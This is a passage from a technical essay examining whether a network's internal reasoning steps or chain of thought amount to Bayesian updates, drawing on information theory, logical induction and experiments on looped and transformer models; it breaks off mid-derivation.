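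This defence can also apply too widely. A model that gives a probability to every next token after every possible text also defines a probability for every whole text. Its forecasts after any opening are exactly what one gets by conditioning that distribution on the opening. In this sense every language model is perfectly Bayesian about the next token, including one with random weights. Calling a model Bayesian is informative only if someone specifies the hypotheses and the prior independently of the model's output, as the experimenters did for the coins, the slot machines and the Gaussian processes. Nobody has such a specification for text in general, so the theorem gives a reason to expect broadly Bayesian forecasts from language models but no exact standard for judging them.

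The theorem also doesn't specify how a network arrives at its forecasts. A network that stores a table of correct posteriors reaches the same minimum loss as one that multiplies priors by likelihoods, if the table covers every past sequence in training. Ortega and colleagues accept this. In their account, training does the work of Bayesian inference in advance and stores the result in the weights, so the network updates "without computing the (typically intractable) Bayesian updates explicitly". The theorem by itself supports only the weakest of the four versions of the claim that a network is Bayesian, the one about behaviour, together with a condition on what the memory can distinguish. Foucault and Meyniel's intervention supports more than that, for networks of 11 units on sequences of zeros and ones.

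The recurrence in the theorem takes in one observation at every step. Suppose a network instead makes ten passes through a loop between observations, and the loss depends only on the forecast after the tenth. The theorem then determines that forecast but does not constrain the states after the first nine passes.

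## The view that steps without new input compute an answer and add no evidence

On this view, the ten passes between two observations are stages of a calculation. The prior and the evidence received before the first pass already determine what the network should conclude, although the network may need all ten passes to work it out. People who hold this view accept that internal steps are useful, but they offer a short proof that the steps are not Bayesian updates about the world.

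### Why a computed state is not evidence

Let θ be an unknown fact about the world, such as whether a coin is biased, and let X be everything the network has to go on. The network computes a state h from X, perhaps with the help of random numbers that have nothing to do with θ. Once X is given, h is equally probable whatever the truth about θ:

P(h | X, θ) = P(h | X)

Now put h into Bayes' rule as if it were a new observation:

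P(θ | X, h) = P(h | X, θ) · P(θ | X) / P(h | X) = P(θ | X)

The two probabilities of h cancel, so the posterior does not change. This holds for any number of passes, and for hidden vectors as well as written text. An ideal Bayesian who has seen X already holds P(θ | X), so h gives her no new evidence.

The data processing inequality extends the result to someone who sees h without X. Write I(θ; X) for the mutual information between θ and X, which is the average number of bits by which learning X reduces uncertainty about θ. One can split the information in X and h together in two ways:

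I(θ; X, h) = I(θ; X) + I(θ; h | X) = I(θ; h) + I(θ; X | h)

The term I(θ; h | X) is zero, by the argument just given, and I(θ; X | h) can't be negative, so I(θ; h) ≤ I(θ; X). The two sides are equal only when h is a sufficient statistic for θ. One flip of the coin from the earlier examples provides roughly 0.073 bits of information about whether the coin is biased. If a network wrote a page of analysis based only on that flip, the page would still provide at most that much information about whether the coin is biased.

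Sampling a step at random adds no evidence either. *Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (2026) points out that a random process creates information, but none about anything earlier in the chain. Suppose a network is given one flip and then writes "biased" with the probability Bayes' rule gives, which is 0.615 after a head and 0.286 after a tail. The flip is a head and the network writes "biased". Someone who reads the word without seeing the flip should put the probability of bias at 0.55, because the random draw makes the word less informative than the flip. Someone who sees both should stay at 0.615. A reader who treats the word as a second, independent piece of evidence will wrongly go up to 0.661.

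*Probe Before You Preach* (Xu and Yu, 2026) states the result for chain of thought, using the example of diagnosing students' algebra mistakes. A student answers −4 to (−2)². She may have squared 2 and then attached the minus sign, or multiplied −2 by 2. If a language model writes a chain of thought C from the problem and the answer alone, then I(Z; C | problem, answer) = 0, where Z is the student's actual mistake. However long the chain is, it adds no evidence about which mistake she made. Asking her for (−3)² might show which, because the two mistakes then give −9 and −6.

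The proof depends on what X includes. Xu and Yu assume a fixed model, but a language model's weights store a great deal about the world from training, and a chain of thought can state some of it. The chain may therefore inform a person who has only the prompt, but it adds no information beyond the prompt and the weights, both of which the network already has.

*Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information* (2025) reports that the hidden states at certain reasoning tokens have unusually high mutual information with the correct answer, and that preventing a model from writing those tokens significantly lowers its mathematics scores. This does not contradict the inequality, which limits the information a state can have about the answer to what the whole input contains, not to what the previous state contained. A transformer attends to the question again at every token, so a later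 state can contain more information about the answer than an earlier one. In a mathematics problem the question already determines the answer, so the limit is as high as it could be. The phrase "stepwise information gains", used in *Think or Not?* (2025), is harmless if it refers to a model's uncertainty about its own answer, but misleading if anyone takes the gains for evidence about the world.

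In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) accept the inequality but object that it assumes an observer with unlimited computation. The next view starts from that objection.

### Internal steps as a route to the posterior

If internal steps add no evidence, their most obvious use is to compute the posterior, which takes a lot of computation. A Sudoku with 50 empty cells can be filled in 9⁵⁰ ways, about 5 × 10⁴⁷, which is too many to score one by one. For problems this large, statisticians use algorithms that start with a crude guess and improve it step by step, without new data.

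In the Kalman filter example, where the prior had mean 0 and variance 1 and the noise had variance 1, the first observation, 4, gave a posterior mean of 2. Up to a constant, the log posterior at a guess m is −m²/2 − (4 − m)²/2, and its slope is 4 − 2m. An algorithm that climbs this slope with step size 0.25 does the following:

m ← m + 0.25 (4 − 2m)

The table compares it with a network that repeatedly applies Bayes' rule to the same observation, using each posterior as the next prior.

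| Steps taken | Gradient steps: mean | Bayes' rule reapplied: mean | Bayes' rule reapplied: variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.67 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3 | 1/4 |
| 10 | 1.998 | 3.64 | 1/11 |
| limit | 2 | 4 | 0 |

The first update is correct, and each repetition makes the result worse. After ten steps the network has counted one observation ten times, and the probability it assigns to the hidden quantity being 4 is approaching 1.

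Both procedures use the number 4 at every step, so reusing the input is not in itself the mistake. They differ in how they use the old state. Bayes' rule treats it as the prior, whereas the gradient step has a separate term for the prior in the slope, −m, and treats the old state only as the search's current position. A search started at 10 would move to 6, 4 and 3 on its way to 2, and one started at 0 with a step size of 0.75 would move to 3, 1.5, 2.25 and 1.875. These intermediate values depend on the starting point and step size, and only the end point, 2, is what someone with this prior and this observation should believe under Bayes' rule.

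This suggests a test for looped networks, many of which feed the input back in on every pass. Researchers can run extra loops and see whether the output settles at the posterior or moves past it and grows more confident.

Internal steps can be Bayesian updates if they divide the evidence between them. For example, the network can raise the likelihood to the power 1/4 and apply it four times, which moves the mean to 0.8, 1.33, 1.71 and then exactly 2. Each step has the form of Bayes' rule, and together the four steps count the observation once. But the first three states give the observation too little weight, and a fifth step would overcount it, so the number of steps has to be set in advance.

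Variational inference, a standard approximate method, picks a simple family of distributions and moves toward the member with the smallest KL divergence from the posterior. The gradient steps above are an example. If the family consists of normal distributions with mean m and variance 1/2, the divergence is (m − 2)², which falls from 4 to 1, 0.25 and 0.06 over the first three steps.

Message passing is an inference method for problems with many linked unknowns. In each round, the algorithm sends a summary of the evidence along every link, leaving out whatever came from the receiving end so that it isn't counted twice. The answers are exact after enough rounds if the links form a tree. If the links contain a cycle, evidence can travel round it and be counted again, a well-known fault that may make the algorithm overconfident.

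Sequential Monte Carlo keeps a population of weighted guesses, called particles. It moves them by a convenient rule, called the proposal, and then adjusts their weights to correct for the difference between the proposal and the posterior. For example, if the proposal labels 90% of the particles "biased" when the posterior probability of that label is 0.615, giving each of those particles a weight of 0.68 and each of the others 3.85 restores the right proportions.

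### Recursive Inference Machines

*Recursive Inference Machines for Neural Reasoning* (Komisarczyk, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to looped networks that solve puzzles. The machine takes a problem x and keeps a hidden state z and a current solution y. A Solver proposes a new state from the old state, the solution and the problem. After T rounds, a Generator proposes a new solution from the states. A Reweighter combines each proposal with earlier values. The cycle runs N times, and no input arrives after x.

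The Tiny Recursive Model, one of the small looped puzzle solvers described earlier, fits this scheme with a Reweighter that does nothing, so each proposal replaces the old value. Komisarczyk and colleagues conclude that the model carries out the proposal half of sequential Monte Carlo and omits the correction. They added a correction in two forms. RIMA takes a moving average of the proposed state z̃ and the old state z, αz̃ + (1 − α)z, where a small learned layer sets α from z̃. RIMformer applies a transformer block to the whole history of states.

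The table gives the percentage of test problems solved. ARC-AGI consists of puzzles on coloured grids, and a puzzle counts as solved only if the model's top answer is correct.

| Benchmark | No reweighting | RIMA | RIMformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 40.5 | 42.5 | 43.25 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 4.6 | 9.9 | 5.83 |
| Sudoku-Extreme | 87.16 | 89.34 | 80.21 |
| Maze-Hard | 85.3 | 87.0 | 87.7 |

RIMA outperforms the machine without a real Reweighter, but RIMformer scores almost seven points below it on Sudoku, although Komisarczyk and colleagues write that the machines with a real Reweighter "consistently outperform" the one without. Their further tests on Sudoku make reweighting itself look less important, because accuracy improved only when α depended on the proposed state. When they fixed α at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, accuracy was between 74.52% and 85.29%, always below the model with no reweighting.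 A learned but constant α gave 84.27%.

This is weak evidence that these networks perform approximate Bayesian inference. Komisarczyk and colleagues describe the hidden states as sufficient statistics for unnormalized beliefs, and the learned steps as moves toward regions of high posterior probability, but they prove neither claim. Sequential Monte Carlo uses a population of states, with weights that correct for the discrepancy between the proposal and a target distribution, whereas RIMA has a single state and no stated target. They also note that RIMA's gated average is similar to what a GRU does, so the improvement may just be the usual benefit of gating. The experiments scored final answers and did not test whether the intermediate states approximate a posterior.

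A different system, TabRIM, does have a guarantee. It predicts a diagnosis from a patient's record when some of the entries are wrong. It is built on TabPFN, a transformer trained on artificial datasets by the method that Müller and colleagues introduced. TabRIM uses Gibbs sampling, which redraws one entry at a time from its distribution given all the others. It then weights each cleaned-up record by how well it explains the noisy one and averages the resulting predictions. This average converges on the correct posterior predictive if the noise model is right, TabPFN's conditional distributions are accurate, and the sampler runs for long enough.

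Komisarczyk and colleagues replaced a quarter of the entries in two medical test sets with random values. They scored the predictions by the probability that a patient with the condition ranks above one without it. The score rose from 0.85 to 0.87 for heart disease and from 0.63 to 0.74 for breast cancer. The record didn't change during sampling, so internal steps seem to improve an inference here. However, the sampler discarded five draws and kept ten, which is very few for a guarantee that depends on convergence. TabRIM also has a model of the noise, which plain TabPFN lacks, and some of the gain may come from that model.

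### Chain of thought as a hidden variable

For a question Q, an answer A and a chain of reasoning R, probability theory gives

P(A | Q) = Σ_R P(A | Q, R) · P(R | Q)

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, build their training method on this sum and distinguish it from the probability the same model gives to an answer when it has to respond at once. The two would be equal in a coherent set of beliefs, but a language model computes them in different ways.

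In the formula, a written chain is one draw of a hidden variable. Suppose someone asks a model whether an undated letter is from before 1900. The model's chain begins "the mother wrote it" with probability 0.7, which leads to a probability of 0.9 for the early date, and "the daughter wrote it" with probability 0.3, which leads to 0.2. The overall probability is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. If the model happens to write "the mother wrote it", its next forecast will be 0.9. That would be correct if someone had found out that the mother wrote the letter, but the model only sampled the sentence at random, so the evidence still supports 0.69. Averaging the forecasts from many chains can recover that probability.

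The jump to 0.9 satisfies the martingale property because the average over the two possible chains is 0.69. A model could therefore pass the martingale test while treating its own guesses as facts.

During training, the correct answer comes from outside the model, so Bayes' rule applies to the chains as usual. If the trainer reveals that the letter is from before 1900, the posterior probability of the mother chain is 0.63/0.69 = 0.91. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) describes sampling chains from this posterior and training the model on them. Zhou and colleagues instead train a second network, which sees the answer as a hint, to write chains that lead to it. No hint is available when the model answers a new question. For this case, *Latent Chain-of-Thought for Visual Reasoning* (2025) proposes sampling several chains and choosing the answer with the highest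 estimated total probability, so that the choice doesn't depend on a single draw.

Latent-thought models write no reasoning text. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) defines one type, continuous-thought models, by a recursion in which each "latent thought" depends only on the prompt and earlier thoughts. If the recursion involves no random draw, the prompt determines every latent thought, and the proof applies directly.

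Mohsin and Abdulrashid (2025), in *Few-Shot Multimodal Medical Imaging*, take the opposite approach and interpret chain of thought as a series of Bayesian updates. For a diagnosis y, an image x, a clinical record t and reasoning steps s₁, s₂ and so on, they write

p(y | sᵢ, x, t) = [p(sᵢ | y, x, t) / p(sᵢ | x, t)] · p(y | sᵢ₋₁, x, t)

and describe each step as additional evidence. But if a model writes sᵢ using only the image, the record, its earlier steps and independent random numbers, then sᵢ is equally probable whatever the diagnosis, once those are given. A correctly computed ratio is therefore one, and the belief doesn't move. Mohsin and Abdulrashid also claim that each step contributes an information gain that is never negative. That is true, but for self-written steps the gain is zero, so their predicted fall in uncertainty doesn't follow. Their experiment varies the number of labelled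 training examples and leaves the formula untested.

Using the formula with ratios above one would repeat the mistake in the table. Suppose a shadow on a scan multiplies the odds of a disease by 1.6, starting from even odds, and the model writes three remarks about the shadow. Counting each remark as separate evidence gives a probability of 0.80, but the scan supports only 0.615. A second scan, a laboratory result or a page from a search engine could justify a further update, because its content depends on something the model did not already have.

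### Why reasoning helps when no data arrive

*Quiet-STaR* (2024), which describes how to train models to write short rationales between words of ordinary text, concedes that rationales have "in principle" no advantage for a model that already predicts text optimally. Yet they help real models, and Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) had already argued in *Why think step by step?* that this is because training data come in local clusters and reasoning connects things that a model has learned separately. For example, pages about France give its capital and pages about Paris give its climate, but few pages mention France together with the climate of its capital. A model that first writes "the capital of France is Paris" can use two well-learned connections in place of one it has hardly seen.

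They proved a version of this for a model trained only on neighbouring pairs of variables in a chain. Training minimizes the model's prediction loss plus a penalty that pulls it toward uniform guesses. The model that minimizes this total mixes the true probabilities with uniform ones for pairs it has seen, and guesses uniformly for variables it has never seen together.

For example, let A, B and C be binary, with each variable matching the one before it 90% of the time. If A is 1, the true probability that C is 1 is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A model that gives the truth a weight of 0.9 estimates the probability of each match as 0.86. It answers 0.5 when asked about C directly, but if it averages over B's two values, it gets 0.86² + 0.14² = 0.76. The proof also requires a symmetry in the conditional probabilities, which this example has.

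Prystawski and colleagues generated ten networks of 100 binary variables with random links, and trained a small GPT-2-style transformer on a million samples from each. In the main condition, each sample contained only variables close together in the network. They kept certain strongly related pairs from ever appearing together, then asked the model for the probability of one member of such a pair given the other. The model either answered directly or first generated values for other variables, in which case they averaged over ten such chains.

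Generating intermediate variables significantly reduced the error when the training samples were local. It worked about as well when the model picked the variables as when the researchers supplied the ideal ones, while irrelevant variables didn't help. Generating intermediate variables made little difference when samples contained nearly all the variables. It failed to produce accurate estimates when the samples were clusters of variables that had little influence on one another, because the model then had no reliable links to connect. Direct answers were already almost perfect for pairs of variables that appeared together in local training samples.

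These results fit the no-new-evidence view well. The links were in the weights before the question was asked, and the chain combined them. The number of chains also had the effect that the hidden-variable account predicts. With only one or two chains, the error was larger than for a direct answer, because an answer from a single chain depends on one random draw. The advantage appeared when the researchers averaged over more than three chains.

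The model trained on local samples also needed less data when it used reasoning, approaching its best accuracy after about 200 million tokens. A model trained on complete samples, including the tested pairs, needed about 650 million to reach the same accuracy when answering directly.

Prystawski and colleagues caution that their worlds are very simple, and that their theorem doesn't explain why the transformers tended to predict the overall frequency of the target variable for unseen pairs instead of guessing uniformly.

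Later work on language models has mostly extended the idea without repeating the experiment. *The Signal is in the Steps* (2025) reinterprets locality as coverage, arguing that individual reasoning steps recur across many training problems while whole solutions are rare. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) makes the related claim that chain of thought works to the extent that test questions resemble the training data.

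*What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026) reports that scrambling the words of written rationales reduced their benefit, but that much of it returned when each word kept the one or two words before it. This dependence on neighbouring words is a different kind of locality, and it suggests that some of the benefit comes from word associations rather than a chain of valid inferences.

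*The Curse of CoT* (2025) found that writing out reasoning before answering also lowered accuracy on tasks in which the model must infer a pattern from examples in its prompt. To find out why, the researchers had models write irrelevant filler before answering. The results supported their suspicion that part of the drop comes from the distance that the extra text puts between the examples and the answer. All the evidence was still in the context, but the models made worse use of it.

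## The view that the result of a calculation can itself be evidence

The proof that internal steps add no evidence applies to a reasoner who has already drawn every conclusion that her information allows. But people and networks can have every number a calculation needs and still be unsure of the result, which is called logical uncertainty. On the view in this section, a reasoner can assign probabilities to the result of an unfinished calculation and revise them as the work goes on, by Bayes' rule or something close to it. An internal step can then be a real update about the calculation.

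*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference with a computer whose program we know. If its input was a coin toss that we didn't see, we can't work out the output just by thinking. We can if the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even.

### Logical omniscience

Standard probability theory has no room for uncertainty about the digit. If A implies B, then B is true in every case in which A is true, so

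P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) ≥ P(A)

Now let B be any statement that has a proof. Every statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2", so B must be at least as probable as "1 + 1 = 2", which has probability 1. A reasoner who obeys the theory is therefore certain of every provable statement, however long the proof. This requirement is called logical omniscience, and it rules out learning by thinking, because conditioning on a statement with probability 1 changes nothing:

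P(H | B) = P(H and B) / P(B) = P(H)

By this standard a mathematician who finds a proof after ten years of work has learned nothing. She was merely irrational for ten years.

The usual argument for obeying probability theory also implies that a rational person must be certain of every theorem. It holds that a rational person never accepts a set of bets that loses money in every possible state of the world. A theorem is true in every state, so anyone who bets against one is sure to lose. Garber (1983), in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, calls this result absurd. He writes that not knowing the smallest prime above one million should be no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress has.

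### Is 1,001 prime?

Suppose a reasoner wants to know whether 1,001 is prime and can only try one small divisor at a time. Near a large number N, about one number in ln N is prime. For 1,001 that is one in 6.91, so if she treats 1,001 as a random number of its size, she starts with a probability of 0.145. She then finds that 2 does not divide it. No prime of this size is divisible by 2, and half of all numbers aren't either, so Bayes' rule gives

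P(prime | 2 does not divide it) = 1 × 0.145 / (1/2) = 0.29

The same calculation works for the next divisors. Two thirds of the remaining numbers are not divisible by 3, four fifths are not divisible by 5, and six sevenths are not divisible by 7.

| Divisor tried | Chance that it won't divide | Belief if it doesn't | Actual result | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | – | – | – | 0.145 |
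| 2 | 1/2 | 0.29 | does not divide | 0.29 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 0.43 | does not divide | 0.43 |
| 5 | 4/5 | 0.54 | does not divide | 0.54 |
| 7 | 6/7 | 0.633 | divides (7 × 143) | 0 |

Her beliefs have the martingale property. Before she tries 7, she expects her next belief to be 0.633 with probability 6/7 and 0 with probability 1/7, which averages 0.54, her present belief. Her belief could fall to 0, but she had no reason to expect it to move down on average. An ideal Bayesian's belief would not change at all, because it would give "1,001 is prime" a probability of 0 from the start.

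The same four divisions are therefore four Bayesian updates for the limited reasoner but none for the ideal Bayesian, who already knows the answer from the input "1,001". The limited reasoner knows from the input only that the number belongs to a large class, which each division then narrows.

The looped network from the coin example can be described in the same way. Given heads, heads, tails, it put the probability that the coin is biased at 0.6 after one loop and 0.506 after five. Suppose that after the first loop it is unsure what the flips imply, and gives equal probability to two possible values of the correct posterior, 0.506 and 0.694. Its probability of bias is then their average, 0.6. Finishing the arithmetic rules out 0.694, so the probability falls to 0.506. The flips gave no further evidence about the coin, but the network's probability changed because it had depended on an unfinished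 calculation. A calculator's reply has the same effect as the network's own arithmetic, and counted as an evidence step only because it comes from outside the network.

### Three ways to relax the requirement

Ian Hacking's "Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability" (1967) keeps the rules of probability but makes them depend on what a person knows. She must be certain of a logical truth only once she knows that it is one, and must give B at least the probability of A only once she has established that A implies B. She is therefore not irrational if she is unsure of a logical truth she hasn't yet recognised. But as Garrabrant and colleagues point out, this doesn't settle what her probabilities should be before she has the proof. Those are the probabilities that matter for modelling a calculation in progress.

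The statistician I. J. Good allowed probabilities to change through reasoning alone. He first called them "evolving probabilities" and later preferred "dynamic probability". A 1977 paper of his connects the idea with computer chess, where a program's estimate of a position changes as it looks further ahead, even though no piece has moved. In Garber's reconstruction of the idea, someone who learns that h entails e should set the probability of e given h to 1, then adjust her other beliefs until they are as coherent as she can make them.

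Garber objects that this instruction leaves too much open. Suppose someone gives h a probability of 0.4 and "h and e" a probability of 0.3. Once she knows that h entails e, the two must be equal. She could lower the first to 0.3, raise the second to 0.4, or move both to 0.5, so the discovery might lower her confidence in h, leave it unchanged or raise it. If a network had the same freedom, almost any change of state after an internal step would be acceptable.

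Garber proposes treating the logical fact as an ordinary piece of evidence and conditioning on it. He wanted to explain how a fact that scientists already know can support a new theory. Astronomers had known about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit for over half a century when Einstein showed in 1915 that his theory of gravity explained it, and this increased his confidence in the theory. But evidence that is already certain can't raise the probability of anything. Garber's answer is that Einstein's confidence rose because he learned that the theory entails the anomaly.

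To allow a probability below 1 for such a fact, Garber gives up the idea of a single language in which a reasoner could state everything. He compares Bayesian theory to a hand-held calculator, into which a person enters only the sentences relevant to the problem. The person enters "h entails e" as a single unanalysed sentence, like "it is raining". The possible states of the world are then all the ways of making the entered sentences true or false. Some of these make "h entails e" false, so a person can bet against it without being sure to lose. Garber adds one constraint, that e must be true whenever h and "h entails e" are both true. He proves that a person can give nearly all sentences of the form "h entails e" probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 without violating this constraint or the rules of probability.

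In Garber's numerical example, e is already certain, and h and "h entails e" each have a probability of 0.4. The probability that both are true is 0.3, so when the reasoner discovers the entailment, the probability of h rises to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. With the same starting probabilities, a joint probability of 0.16 would have left h at 0.4, and one of 0.06 would have lowered it to 0.15. Garber shows that discovering the entailment raises confidence in h only if the reasoner thought the entailment more likely if h is true than if it is false. He says he could not specify in any illuminating way when it is reasonable to think this.

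The 1,001 example follows Garber's method. The reasoner treats "7 divides 1,001" as an unanalysed sentence with a probability of 1/7, and respects only one mathematical constraint, that a prime this large is not divisible by 7. The likelihoods are easy to find in this example because they follow from number theory.

### Logical induction

Garber's method handles a few sentences at a time. Garrabrant and colleagues wanted probabilities for every sentence of a formal language, and a standard for judging them that a limited reasoner could meet. They weakened the betting argument to get this standard. Under the usual argument, anyone who knows a logical fact that you don't can win money from you with certainty, so only a reasoner who knows every logical fact is safe. They require only that nobody with limited computing power can keep winning money from the reasoner forever.

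Each day the reasoner posts a price between $0 and $1 for a share in every sentence. A share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, and its price is her probability for the sentence. A slow deductive process publishes theorems, for example by publishing on day n all those with proofs of at most n characters. A trader is a procedure that produces a trading strategy for each day, and the strategy sets what to buy and sell based on the prices so far. The trader is efficiently computable if its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

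On a given day, a trader's holdings have a value under every way of labelling sentences true or false that is consistent with basic logic and the theorems published so far. The trader exploits the market if, over all days, these values never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper bound. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no efficiently computable trader exploits.

For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always 50 cents and a trader buys one share every day. Until the theorem is proved, the trader may be losing 50 cents a day. After that, every share is worth a dollar, so the trader gains 50 cents a day forever. It risked only what it spent before the proof, so these prices fail the criterion.

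Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer can calculate a logical inductor for any deductive process. They derive each of its other properties from the criterion by describing a trader who would profit if the property failed. For example, the price of each sentence must settle, because if it kept swinging between two levels, a trader could repeatedly buy low and sell high. In the limit, the prices obey all the rules of probability. Long before that, they come to reflect patterns that deduction is too slow to confirm. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this in general. The inductor comes to give a high probability to the claim that the program will output one of those numbers on each new input, before anyone could run it. And if the late digits of π are hard to predict, the inductor comes to give a probability of about 10% to the claim that the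 nth digit is a 7.

The criterion also restricts a logical inductor to using frequency-based estimates only where efficient traders can't do better. For example, a trader has time on day n to test whether n is prime by trial division, so the inductor can't keep pricing "n is prime" at 1/ln n. For large n, its price on day n must approach 0 or 1.

The guarantee about predictable updates resembles the martingale property. If an endless list of sentences were easy to write down, and the nth sentence cost 30 cents on day n but always rose above 50 cents later, a trader could buy each one at 30 and sell it at 50, so this can't continue indefinitely. In general, if later prices reliably reach some level, the price on day n must already be close to that level once n is large enough. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a theorem called "No Expected Net Update", the counterpart of the martingale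 property for these prices. Most of their guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful bound on how long that is.

The algorithm that produces the prices does not condition by Bayes' rule, because it never multiplies a prior by a likelihood. Each day it combines the traders on an ever longer list into one "supertrader" and searches for prices at which the supertrader would make no trades. Such prices exist because a trader's orders must vary continuously with the price, so a trader that would buy at one price and sell at a higher one would do neither at some price in between. The search uses the published theorems to limit what the traders can gain or lose.

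A logical inductor can raise the probability of a hypothesis after setting it to 0, which a Bayesian can never do. Garrabrant and colleagues show that someone could set every price to 0 on day 23 and the whole sequence would still satisfy the criterion. Conditioning all the prices on a new axiom does produce a logical inductor for the enlarged set of axioms, but this is a way of adding assumptions, not how prices change from one day to the next.

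The day 23 result also limits what we can learn about networks from the theory. A reasoner can go wrong on any finite number of days without violating the criterion, so nothing a network does in ten loops, or in ten thousand, could violate it either. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their account as theoretically interesting "but ultimately impractical". Its value for the dispute over internal steps is that it proves a reasoner can have well-behaved probabilities about calculations without being omniscient, and that those probabilities need not change by Bayes' rule.

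### Information that a limited observer can use

The theories so far concern what a limited reasoner should believe. Separate work measures how much information a limited observer can extract from data, and one result seems to contradict the data processing inequality. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) starts with encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. In ordinary information theory, the messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, although nobody without the key can learn anything from them. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), which applies the theory, adds that decrypting the messages increases the usable information.

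The definition begins with a set V of predictors that the observer is able to use. Let H_V(Y) be the lowest expected log loss that any of them achieves when predicting Y without data, and H_V(Y | X) the lowest that any achieves with X as input. The usable information is the improvement:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

An internal step can increase usable information. For example, let X be two flips of a fair coin, and let Y be whether they match. Suppose the observer can only take a weighted sum of its inputs and turn it into a probability with a sigmoid, as the last layer of many networks does. No choice of weights separates heads-heads and tails-tails from the two mixed results, so the best forecast is always 0.5 and the usable information is zero. If an earlier part of the network compares the flips and passes on a 1 when they match and a 0 when they don't, the same last layer can predict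 Y as accurately as one likes, and the usable information is one bit.

The mutual information between the flips and Y was one bit both before and after the comparison. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, which rules out only an increase in mutual information. The comparison increased the part of that information that this particular observer could use. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information, so there is no such increase.

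The inequality still limits what computation can achieve. If the observer can at least state the correct base rate, usable information cannot exceed mutual information, so internal steps can at most make all of the mutual information usable.

Finzi and colleagues focus more on what an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. They consider the shortest description of the data that uses a model able to run within a fixed computing budget. This description consists of the model and whatever the model fails to predict. They call the information in the model epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity. The rest looks random to this observer, even if a longer calculation would have predicted it.

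Epiplexity was introduced partly to explain why synthetic data and self-play can teach a network useful behaviour. In classical information theory, the output of a deterministic program contains no more information than the program and its input. But a learner that sees only the output, and can't infer the program from it, still has structure to discover. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) gives the example of a risk model that learns about crises from a deterministic simulator. If the model is also given the simulator's code, the epiplexity of the simulated data can fall sharply.

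That last point makes epiplexity an awkward fit for reasoning steps. When a network writes a chain of thought, its weights already contain the program that produced the text, so the structure in the text may not be new to it. Epiplexity fits training better, because a learner in training extracts structure and stores it. Finzi and colleagues also caution that epiplexity measures how much structure an observer extracts, not whether that structure is relevant to a given task. Neither measure tests whether beliefs change as Bayes' rule requires. For example, a network could gain a full bit of usable information and use it to make worse forecasts.

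### Where the likelihoods come from

The main objection to treating internal steps as Bayesian updates is that Bayes' rule needs hypotheses and likelihoods, and here an outside observer has to supply them. In the 1,001 example, we chose to treat the number as a random one of its size. But 1,001 is also 10³ + 1, and every number of the form a³ + 1 above 2 is composite, because a³ + 1 = (a + 1)(a² − a + 1). A reasoner who put 1,001 in that class would start with a probability of 0 that it is prime. The likelihoods in the table are also only approximations. If no prime up to 31 divided a number near 1,001, the number would have to be prime, but continuing the table's multiplication gives a probability of only 0.947.

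Without agreed likelihoods, the claim is also too easy to satisfy. Suppose a network's belief that 1,001 is prime jumped from 0.145 to 0.9 in one pass. That is an exact Bayesian update for a reasoner who thought the result of the pass 53 times as probable if the number is prime as if it is not. An observer can always find such a ratio afterwards, unless the belief started at 0 or 1. Nobody has shown that a trained network contains probabilities for the results of its own next steps, so the ratios so far exist only in the observer's description. Garber faced the same difficulty with scientists, and left it to historians to find out what Einstein had thought likely.

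The best reply is that training can supply the likelihoods without anyone choosing them and without the network storing them separately. Suppose we train a looped network on many numbers, using log loss to score its forecast after every pass. Let qₖ be the probability it gives after pass k that the number is prime. If the network reaches the lowest loss available to it, and qₖ₊₁ can't be improved by also using qₖ, then qₖ₊₁ is the share of primes among all training numbers with the same pair of forecasts. Among all the numbers with a given qₖ, the average of qₖ₊₁ is therefore the share of primes, which is qₖ, so the forecasts have the martingale property. The training data and what the network has computed so far now fix the class that we had to choose by hand.

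This also makes the claim testable. An experimenter can draw numbers in the same proportions as in training, collect those that the network gives a 0.54 probability of being prime after its third pass, and check whether 54% of them are prime and whether the average forecast after the fourth pass is still 0.54. But the reply depends on the network being scored at every pass, because scoring only the final answer leaves the intermediate states unconstrained.

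## The view that another learning procedure describes the updates better

Bayes' rule is one of many procedures for learning from data, and most of the others don't require specifying a prior. On this view, researchers should find out which procedure a trained network applies to the evidence in its context, and should expect that it often won't be Bayesian updating. The two main candidates are gradient descent, run on the examples in the prompt without changing the network's weights, and ridge regression, which fits a line to data while pulling its slope toward zero.

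Most of the evidence comes from one simple problem, linear regression. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg and colleagues (2022) gave transformers prompts of the form x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on. Each x is a list of 20 random numbers, and each y is a weighted sum of them, y = w·x. The weights w stay the same within a prompt but change between prompts, so the transformer has to infer them from the examples to predict the y for a final x. The problem suits this dispute because researchers can calculate the best possible prediction and compare the network's with it.

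### One attention layer, one gradient step

Suppose a prompt contains N examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) and a query x. The squared error of a guess w is

L(w) = (1/2N) Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

Gradient descent moves w in the direction that reduces this error fastest. From w = 0, one step with learning rate η gives w = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, so the prediction for the query is

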